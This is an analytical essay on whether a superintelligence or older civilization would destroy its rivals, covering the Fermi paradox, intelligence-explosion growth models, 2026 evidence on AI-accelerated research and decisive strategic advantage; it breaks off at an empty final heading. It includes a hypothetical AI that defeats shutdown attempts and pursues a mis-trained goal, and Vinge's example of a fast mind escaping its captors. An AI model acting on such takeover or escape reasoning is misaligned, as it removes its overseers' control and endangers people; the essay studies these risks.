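# The technological singularity and whether a superior intelligence would destroy its rivals

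## The claim and the terms it uses

One hypothesis holds that an intelligent species, once its technology passes a certain level, destroys other intelligent species as they appear. Writers have suggested several motives, including greed, paranoia and, as the cosmologist Edward Harrison argued in 1981, prudence. The hypothesis arose as a proposed answer to the Fermi paradox, the tension between the apparent likelihood of alien civilizations and the absence of any sign of them.

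People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) discuss a similar claim, that a machine far more intelligent than humans would destroy them. They usually place the turning point at the technological singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence. The two claims come from different literatures, but the arguments for them share most of their steps, and evidence about one claim often bears on the other.

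### The Fermi paradox, the singularity and superintelligence

The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. The Milky Way holds an estimated 200 to 400 billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun. Even slow starships could settle the whole galaxy in 5 to 50 million years, a short time compared with the ages of those stars. Yet astronomers have searched for signals since 1960 and found none, and nobody has found an alien probe in the Solar System. Perhaps other civilizations hide, die young or are destroyed by an older one, or perhaps there are none. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that scientists know so little about how life begins that there is a substantial chance humans are alone in the observable universe, which would explain the silence without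 a civilization that destroys its rivals.

The technological singularity is a point at which technological growth, usually driven by machine intelligence, accelerates beyond human control or prediction. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of a "singularity" in human history in the 1950s, though he seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word to minds greater than human ones. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The usual mechanism is what I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion, in which intelligent machines design better ones. Many people now use the word more loosely. Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity",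 but he described a smooth exponential curve with no single tipping point. Fast progress alone does not meet the definition above, which also requires that people can no longer control or predict what happens.

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Vinge distinguished a weak form, which is a human-like mind running very fast, from a strong form, which is a different and better kind of mind. At a millionfold speed-up, a year of thought would take about 30 seconds. But speed may not be enough. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would ever arrive at a human insight, even if it ran fast enough to live through a thousand years. He thought that most speculation is about the weak form, but that the strong form would matter more. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that events after the singularity are as unimaginable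 to people "as opera is to a flatworm". If he is right, nobody can be very confident about what a strong superintelligence would want, which weakens predictions that it will kill people as much as predictions that it will be kind.

Vinge had already connected the singularity with the silent sky in his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. In the novel, a few people come out of suspended animation about fifty million years from now and find that the rest of humanity vanished long ago, leaving only ambiguous clues. One of them has spent thousands of years exploring the galaxy and has found two dead civilizations that disappeared in much the same way. In a short afterword, Vinge wrote that a singularity would probably not be a clean vanishing of the human race, but added that such a vanishing would be "the timelike analog of the silence we find all across the sky". Physicists use "timelike" for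 separation in time rather than space, so Vinge was comparing a future Earth empty of people to a present sky empty of neighbors.

That remark doesn't mention a killer. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, a thesis on the idea in science fiction, quotes a passage in which a character finds it "absurd" to call the vanishing "the Extinction", because it was "a Singularity". Stephens takes this to mean that humanity moved on to some state the survivors cannot understand. A species could therefore go quiet without destroying another or being destroyed, so the argument about rivals has to add a reason to kill, which Vinge's comparison lacks. Vinge continued to link the singularity with the question of whether humans are alone. In the 2007 talk, he considered the objection that plans to settle space assume nobody is already using it. He conceded the point and called the two subjects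 "two of the most important practical mysteries that we face".

### The argument in four premises

The joined argument concerns any rival intelligence, meaning any other agent able to compete for resources or threaten the stronger one. Humans, another AI and another civilization all qualify. It runs as follows:

1. Intelligence can run away. An agent that improves its own intelligence, or builds more intelligent successors, can pull far ahead of everyone else.
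2. The leader then passes a threshold, the level of capability past which rivals can no longer prevent their own destruction.
3. The leader has a reason to destroy them.
4. Nothing restrains it. It has no scruple that forbids the act, no third party can punish it, and the costs do not outweigh the gains.

If all four premises hold, the leader destroys its rivals. Because the argument needs all of them, moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones hold should give the whole chain about 41 percent (0.8⁴). The figure is only an illustration, and it covers only this route to destruction. A leader that grew slowly, for instance, could still destroy its rivals.

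The premise about motive comes in two versions. In one, the leader is a badly programmed superintelligence, meaning that its code or training gave it a goal different from the one its makers intended. It destroys its rivals because they occupy or are made of resources it needs for that goal. In the other, the leader's goals may be sane, but it destroys its rivals because they might one day become strong enough to destroy it.

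Each version can supply the motive alone, so refuting one does not refute the other. Giving machines exactly the intended goals would not remove a frightened civilization's motive, and proving that peace always serves equals better than war would not stop a machine that has a mistaken goal and no equals. Suppose the mistaken goal has a 50 percent chance of supplying a motive and prudence has a 40 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6), or 70 percent, and disproving the case from prudence would lower that only to 50 percent. In practice the two are probably somewhat connected, because a machine with the wrong goal has more to fear from its makers, who would want to correct it.

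The first hypothetical case is a machine facing humans. A company owns an AI that does AI research, and each version builds the next one faster than the last. Before long the newest version can run factories and power stations without human help and can defeat any attempt to switch it off. Its makers meant it to serve customers, but they trained it by rewarding the output of a network of chip factories, so it ended up pursuing output. It covers farmland with chip factories, and people starve. No other machine is strong enough to stop it, and its goal gives it no reason to hold back.

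Suppose an old civilization with starships picks up radio signals from a younger civilization 100 light-years away. The signals are already 100 years old, and a ship traveling at a tenth of the speed of light would need another 1,000 years to get there. The younger civilization will therefore have had 1,100 years to develop by the time the ship arrives. The older one cannot predict what it will have become, so it may decide to send a weapon now, while it is surely ahead.

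The premise of runaway intelligence plays a different role in each of these two stories. The machine starts out weaker than the people around it and would have trouble surpassing them without a runaway. The old civilization may have a head start of millions of years, enough to pass the threshold at any ordinary pace. For that civilization, the possibility of a singularity matters mostly because the newcomers might go through one before the ship arrives and become dangerous.

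### What "destroy" covers, and who destroys whom

People discussing this subject often confuse three events: a species destroying itself, a machine destroying its makers, and one species destroying another. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper on whether general intelligence is good for a species that has it, lists several ways humans could now cause their own extinction, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and misaligned superintelligence (superintelligence whose goals conflict with those of its makers). A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave the planet without intelligent life, whereas a superintelligence that killed everyone would still exist and might spread to other stars, though the two may look like the same kind of disaster to humans.

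A machine takeover does not by itself explain why we see no sign of other civilizations, because the machines could spread through the galaxy themselves. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) suggests that civilizations die out through falling population, but an obvious objection is that machines could carry on in place of their makers. The paper restates the Fermi paradox as "Why don't we see machines and AIs colonizing the galaxy?" and answers that machines probably never become conscious and so remain tools. This answer seems weak, because bacteria spread very well, presumably without consciousness, and a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material would not obviously need it either.

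"Destroy" could also mean that the rival is exterminated, displaced or subjugated. Extermination means killing every member of the rival group. Displacement means taking the land, energy or materials that the rival needs, so that it dwindles or never arises. This can happen without hostile intent. The first species to spread through a galaxy might unknowingly use up the places where others would have evolved. Subjugation means that the rival survives but no longer controls its own future. Vinge considered physical extinction a possible result of the singularity but thought it might not be the scariest, and he asked readers to think of the different ways people treat animals. He imagined minds of human ability used as components in larger machines, some of them only to process signals.

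The two motives tend toward different outcomes. A machine that wants raw materials may displace people as builders displace an ants' nest, with no particular interest in them. A leader that acts from prudence wants to end a threat, and permanently disarming the rival might work just as well as killing it. Prudence is therefore a reason to exterminate a rival only if subjugating it is unreliable or takes too many resources. That may well be true across interstellar distances, but it is much less clear on a single planet.

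### Intelligence and power, "could" and "would"

Intelligence is not the same as technological power. The astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver points out that dolphins have had about 20 million years to build a radio telescope and have not done so. An intelligent species in an ocean, with no hands and no fire, might never become dangerous to anyone. Power can also grow without an increase in intelligence. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, but *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* notes that they acquired almost all of their means of wiping themselves out in the last hundred. Evolution could not have improved the human brain much in that time, but the stock of knowledge grew, along with the industry and the number of people using it.

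The argument needs to show that a runaway in intelligence would give the machine enough power to cross the threshold. Vinge thought that a great enough lead in intelligence would do so. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited contact with the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he expected, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to escape. The example is persuasive about escaping from captors, but less so about tasks that take time however fast one thinks, such as running an experiment or building a factory.

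Finally, a leader that could destroy its rivals might not do it. In the same 2007 talk, Vinge said he was not convinced that AIs would exterminate humanity, because he expected them to be wise enough to keep people as a backup. He still thought a singularity was likely within a few decades, so he accepted something close to the premise about runaway intelligence but doubted the conclusion.

How certain the word "would" needs to be depends on what the argument is used for. For people deciding whether to build a superintelligence, a fair chance that it would kill them is already a strong reason for care. Explaining the Fermi paradox, the absence of any sign of other civilizations, requires much more certainty. Sandberg and colleagues point out that even if 99 percent of civilizations annihilated themselves, the remaining 1 percent could still be numerous enough to notice. If civilizations destroy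 each other instead, a single culprit might be enough. Brin, in *Xenology*, gives the example of one civilization accidentally releasing deadly probes. However, that culprit would have to be extremely thorough, and the theory would need to explain why it has not reached humans yet.

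## How machine intelligence could run away

The idea that machine intelligence could run away comes mainly from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could design one better still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument depends on whether each machine can improve on the last by enough, and soon enough, to keep the process going, rather than on when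 the first one is built.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Many people call Good's explosion the singularity, but the word is also used for two other ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, sorted the uses into three schools in 2007. The philosopher David Chalmers recommends his list in *The Singularity* (2010). Good's school is about the feedback loop just described.

Vinge accepted Good's mechanism, but his school is more concerned with how it would limit prediction. He wrote that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can try out ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to do this much faster still would break with the human past as sharply as humans broke with the lower animals. He reported that science-fiction writers, whose job is to imagine the future in detail, already felt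 "an opaque wall" across the future.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a smooth acceleration. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extended the exponential trends of computing to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he repeated both dates in 2024. Yudkowsky argued that Kurzweil's, Good's and Vinge's ideas contradict each other. If Good is right, the trend lines should bend sharply upward once machines do the designing, so nobody can date later events by extending today's lines. If Vinge is right, nobody can say much about 2045.

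Good's meaning matters most for the argument about rivals because it describes how one agent could leave the others behind. Smooth acceleration might advance all the competitors together, and a limit on prediction doesn't imply that anyone is ahead.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers rewrote Good's paragraph as a series of steps, so that an opponent has to say which one fails. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

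1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries here, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers added the condition to each step that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war could prevent this, as could a decision by people or the machines not to continue.

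Chalmers gave two main reasons to expect AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to reproduce what it does. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Getting from AI to AI+ requires what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. Copying a brain more exactly only gives a better copy. Machine learning, in which a system learns its abilities from data, does look extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Companies now build their leading models this way, so this step of the argument looks stronger than it did in 2010, when Chalmers wrote that nobody had come close to finding the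 right algorithms.

The argument depends most on its last step, which assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis. If each machine can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, then after 100 generations the newest machine is nearly 14,000 times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers also described how this could fail. If a 10 percent gain yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, machines would keep improving forever, but their total gain would never exceed about 21 percent.

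Chalmers supported the thesis with the example of the computing pioneer Alan Turing. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average human could design nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad raises several good objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The example comes from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it is poor evidence about the hundredth generation of machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to do what he did. It also isn't obvious that Turing's machines had any design ability, which is the ability that has to grow.

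The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers conceded that if it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale, such as a logarithmic one, on which each tenfold gain counts as a single step. He suggested that instead of general intelligence, the argument needs only some ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming, and other abilities that improve along with it. But then someone has to show that the abilities people worry about, such as making weapons, improve along with programming.

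### The growth condition

Yudkowsky gave a simple picture of a runaway in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that AIs take over the research. The first doubling takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time the speed would have passed every finite value. The weak point is the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of work, since later ones are usually harder.

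Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI systems could do every task in AI research while the stock of computer chips stayed fixed. All progress would then have to come from software, which includes training methods, data and model design as well as ordinary code. In a toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after takes 18, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1, and infinitely many doublings would take 8 months in total.

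Whether machine intelligence runs away depends on whether the work needed for each doubling of the software grows faster or slower than the workforce. Researchers express this with a number called r, the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If S is the level of the software and E is all the research effort so far, S is proportional to E^r. To double S, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. Because the AI researchers run on this software, each doubling also doubles the workforce, which halves the time a given amount of work takes. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

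Progress speeds up if r is above 1, which makes that factor less than 1, and slows down if r is below 1. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.87 times | 6.0, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, 3.4 | 35 months |
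| 1 | the same | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 6.0, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12.0 | 148 months |

At r = 1.25, the intervals form a geometric series that sums to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months using the unrounded factor. At r = 0.8, they have no finite sum. Over the first few doublings, however, the two cases look rather similar, and an outside observer might have trouble telling them apart for a year or two.

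A fizzle can also be fast. Forethought guesses that so many AI researchers would start work at once that the first doubling might take only about a month. Then, even with r = 0.7, the software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought considers that roughly comparable to a year's progress in the best AI systems at the time, from software and hardware combined. An agent might therefore get far ahead of its rivals without an explosion.

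No real process would reach the infinity at 46 months, because the formula stops describing anything possible before then. After 40 doublings at r = 1.25, the software would be about a trillion times as efficient as at the start, and the next doubling would have to take about 17 hours, whereas training a new model now takes months. A given piece of thinking also presumably needs some minimum number of operations, so software can only become so efficient. The supply of chips and of energy to run them is finite too. As the software approaches these limits, r falls below 1 and the runaway growth ends.

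Thorstad gives an example of a formula that broke down in this way. In 1960, when the world's population was growing faster and faster, a well-known model showed that the population would become infinite in 2026 if the pattern continued. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

But the argument about rivals requires only finite growth, enough to make the leader too powerful for anyone to resist. Chalmers thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits, and Forethought says there is "tremendous uncertainty" about how far above the first automated researchers those limits lie. If there is room for only three doublings, the software becomes eight times as efficient, and the result might resemble a few very good years for the computer industry. Twenty doublings would make it about a million times as efficient.

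Even then, a million-fold gain in efficiency might only produce a million times as many researchers of the same quality. That is closer to Vinge's weak form of superintelligence than to his strong one. Forethought also expects software progress to bring new abilities. It considers these more important than efficiency, but they are much harder to measure.

### Diminishing returns

Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would require sustained, accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude, and that this is an extraordinary claim whose defenders haven't produced the evidence it needs. He doesn't claim that such an explosion is physically impossible, but he doubts it mainly because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, each billion dollars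 of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to over 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Using machines as the researchers wouldn't help, he says, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves.

This is surely right, but the r model already includes it. Every doubling in the model is harder than the last, and an explosion can still happen if the difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce. Thorstad's other main example fits an explosion quite well. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took roughly 15 percent more research than the one before. In the r model, the process fizzles only if each doubling takes over 100 percent more research than the last. Transistors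 don't do research, so doubling them doesn't double the number of chip designers. But the example shows that returns can diminish steadily for decades and still be high enough for a runaway, if the product could do the research.

Forethought therefore tries to estimate r for AI software. The best evidence comes from image-recognition programs, for which the research group Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. A preliminary analysis suggested that r is at least as high for language models as for image recognition. Forethought concludes that r is probably above 1.

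These numbers are weak evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also finds that estimates for several kinds of AI software fall on both sides of 1, and points out that the measures of research effort and progress are very imperfect. The image-recognition estimate, for instance, counts the researchers in the field but ignores how good they were. A reader commenting on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a related forecast, complained that half the inputs to one key estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and worried that people would mistake the model's formality for evidence. That worry seems fair. The model shows which number matters, but nobody knows yet whether it is above 1 for the kind of AI that would do the research.

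Thorstad also questions how much additional computing power improves performance. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, researchers have applied exponentially more computing power over time, but performance has improved only linearly. If intelligence works the same way, exponential growth in computing won't produce an intelligence explosion. This partly depends on the scale, as Chalmers warned. The Elo ratings used in chess and Go are logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in Elo could reasonably count as exponential improvement. Still, Thorstad is right to ask for a measure on which growth has the consequences that people claim for it. If computers count as 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972 because a chip now has 33 million times as many transistors, then being a thousand times more intelligent than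 a human may not be very impressive.

### Computing power and experiments

The r model also assumes that research consists of thinking. Much AI research consists of running experiments on expensive chips, and in the scenario the number of chips is fixed. Thorstad points out that if only nine-tenths of a process can be sped up, the whole process can never go more than ten times faster. If a research project takes ten weeks and the researchers spend five of them waiting for experiments to finish, the project would still take five weeks even if an unlimited number of brilliant machines did all the thinking instantly. Doubling the speed of research at all the AI companies would be a big event but not an explosion.

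Forethought accepts that limited computing power and long training runs would slow progress, but it expects ways around both. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training in the past. If they continue to do so, the same chips can run more and more experiments, and each training run can be shorter. The five weeks of waiting would then shrink too, though perhaps more slowly than the time spent thinking. How well this works depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, because an idea that works only in the largest models can't be tested without training one.

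The bottleneck also casts doubt on the estimates of r. Researchers had more and more computing power to experiment with during the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to additional researchers may have come from additional chips. If so, r would be lower when the number of chips is fixed. But Forethought's fixed stock of chips is a simplification, and companies would presumably keep buying more.

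The number of machine researchers is also uncertain. Forethought estimates that the chips needed to train a leading model in early 2025 could afterward run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that within a few years they could run millions. But the first AI systems able to do all of the research may need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. That is still a lot compared with the relatively few people who work on the most advanced models, but it makes a slow start more likely.

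### What AI research showed in 2026

AI already helps human researchers a great deal, though the loop in the r model requires it to do all of the research. The AI company Anthropic reported in 2026 that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI, which doesn't mean they were making eight times as much progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in METR's *Notes* that coding agents had plausibly made individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. A gain like that speeds up research, but progress would run away only if the resulting better models sped up research again by a similar amount, and so on.

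If this were happening, one might expect AI progress to accelerate, and by one measure it has. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). The data cover 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

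The bend in the line may have a more ordinary cause than AI-driven research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a contributor to the web forum LessWrong, points out that the bend coincides with a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as the result of two years of research coming together at once. By many accounts, OpenAI had also failed to make its pretraining runs much bigger in the previous two years. So the company may have fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of human discoveries and then quickly put its unused computing power to work. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that it should be the default explanation. One way to tell would be to wait and see whether loss keeps falling fast. A feedback loop should sustain the pace, whereas on gw's account the decline should eventually slow again as the backlog of old ideas runs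 out.

Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Ben Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In 2026, conversely, loss began to fall much faster, but broad indexes of capability didn't show a matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis that METR researchers published on December 5 to explain this gap. They suggested that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more text while they work on a problem, so a model that predicts text better doesn't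 necessarily gain as much on the indexes.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The fourth measure showed none. It was based on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and companies hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on tasks like that. The acceleration may therefore have been partly limited to what companies were training for. An intelligence explosion should be broader, or at least include the skills needed for AI research.

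In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist reports that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Some people credit Anthropic's speedup to coding agents that help with AI research, but nobody explained OpenAI's that way, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist suspects that both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that it reached Anthropic later. Each company sped up only once, from a roughly straight line of progress to a steeper one.

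In an explosion, the line should keep getting steeper, which isn't the pattern here. But the evidence against an explosion is weak too. At r = 1.25, each doubling takes only 13 percent less time than the one before, which would be hard to see in a few noisy data points. And if people still do an essential part of the research, the loop hasn't closed, so the lack of an explosion in the data is little guide to what will happen once it does.

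People who run the research think this could happen soon. Pachocki thinks AI might help bring about a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027, according to Lorica. He proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, and promise not to cross each one until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 by publishing his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement is another name for Good's feedback loop. He also noted that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. If companies limited only pretraining, they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, or use the time to find better training methods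 and then advance faster. Under such an agreement, companies would be trying to block the last step of Chalmers's argument by choosing not to continue.

### Has the singularity already begun?

Several technology leaders have nevertheless announced that the singularity is here. Sam Altman posted in January 2025 that he was "near the singularity; unclear which side". That June, he argued in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that AI was past the event horizon, a term for the boundary of a black hole. In July 2026, he and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company SpaceXAI, both said that the singularity had arrived. In August, Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, dated its start to January 1, 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, more cautiously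 said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity".

Whether they are right depends on what they mean. Altman's single exponential curve is Kurzweil's smooth acceleration. The claim is easy to defend in that sense, though an exponential curve has no special point at which anything begins. In Good's sense, the claim would mean that machines now design better machines without needing people. The faster progress in loss and on the capability indexes doesn't establish that, because human research might explain it.

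In 1993, Vinge anticipated the objection that people have redefined the word "singularity". He called minds greater than human ones "the essence of the Singularity" and wrote that without them there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. The computer scientist Grady Booch has complained that the term is so imprecise and emotionally charged that it is hard to discuss rationally. Most of those who say the singularity has begun also run companies that build or use AI, so they have some reason to choose a generous definition.

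Vinge also predicted that if the singularity were not going to happen, computer hardware would become very powerful and then level off, because nobody had managed to automate the design work needed to improve it further. Automation of design work is still a better sign of whether the singularity is coming than any announcement. Lorica plans to watch it in 2027 by asking how much of the work of developing new models is done by AI.

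## When one intelligence is beyond a rival's power to resist

An intelligence explosion would put one machine far ahead of its rivals, but they may still be able to defend themselves. Whether they can depends on their own capabilities as much as on the leader's. A machine that could defeat every army in the world might lose to one that another company finished a month later. Similarly, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that very advanced AI might let one country dominate competitors that have only today's AI, but perhaps not competitors whose AI is slightly behind its own.

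The threshold can also move without any change in the leader's intelligence. If people let an AI run more of their power stations, factories and weapons, it can destroy them more easily. A plan that would work against people who trust their machines might fail if they expect an attack.

Being past the threshold doesn't make an attack safe. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were both past it, because each could destroy the other and neither could have prevented it. But whichever side struck first would probably have been destroyed in retaliation. A leader with any interest in its own survival needs to be able to destroy its rivals without being destroyed in return.

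### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead of this kind a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Katja Grace explains in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of the relevant chapter, that a project gains this advantage if it is far enough ahead of the others. Faster growth in capability widens the lead, while a rapid spread of ideas narrows it. In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

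A project with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to form a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship could qualify, but so could a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligence, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. The inhabitants might still pursue their own goals, much as people do in a liberal democracy. A singleton therefore doesn't have to destroy its rivals if it can keep them from threatening its supremacy.

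A technological leader could form a singleton only by using its lead to stop others from catching up, at least in the technologies that matter for its security. To last, the singleton would also need to prevent challenges from within, perhaps through surveillance. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one. He adds that a world government wouldn't count as a singleton if alien civilizations were within reach of Earth, though the universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect each other.

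A leader might also have the advantage and decline to use it. Readers of Grace's summary argued about the years just after 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs. One thought the country could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to the Germans, so losing a few more cities might not have been decisive. A third pointed out that a government would probably refuse a gamble with even odds of world domination or ruin, but a machine with no aversion to risk might accept it.

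### A one-year lead

Suppose two companies follow the same path of progress, but one is a year behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower. It might have a capability of 2 when the follower has 1, and ten years later the two would have 2,048 and 1,024. The absolute gap would have grown from 1 to 1,024, but the ratio would be the same. It is unclear whether being twice as capable is enough to defeat a rival.

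Now suppose that capability grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the time in years and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Growth in the r model has this general shape if r is above 1. The follower's capability is what the leader's was a year earlier, or 1/(T − t + 1). The leader's capability divided by the follower's is therefore 1 + 1/(T − t), which grows without limit as t approaches T.

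| Time left before T | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 month | 12 | 0.92 | 13 |
| 1 day | 365 | 0.997 | 366 |

The follower advances exactly as fast as the leader did a year before, and its own growth is speeding up. But in the leader's last month before T, being a year behind means being very far behind in capability. Runaway growth is important to the argument because it can turn an ordinary lead, of the size that companies often have, into an overwhelming one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the corresponding view the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters hold that once AI automates AI research, the gap between the leader and everyone else will widen ever faster, so that even a small head start becomes insurmountable.

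But growth can't continue to infinity. Suppose no machine can exceed a capability of 1,000. The leader reaches that ceiling about nine hours before T, and the follower reaches it a year later. The leader is more than ten times as capable as the follower for about 13 months, after which the two are equal. A runaway would therefore give the leader only temporary dominance, and the leader would have to use that time to do something lasting, such as stopping the follower's project or taking something the follower can't take back. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of energy. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that used a temporary lead to seize the solar system's resources would still control nearly everything after its rivals had caught up technologically.

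In Forethought's own model, the leading country starts with a larger economy instead of a head start in time. Each country's output follows the formula Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting output, k is a constant and t is time, so bigger economies grow faster. If one country starts with twice the output of another, the smaller country's output will only have doubled by the time the larger country's becomes infinite.

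### Copying, trade and coalitions

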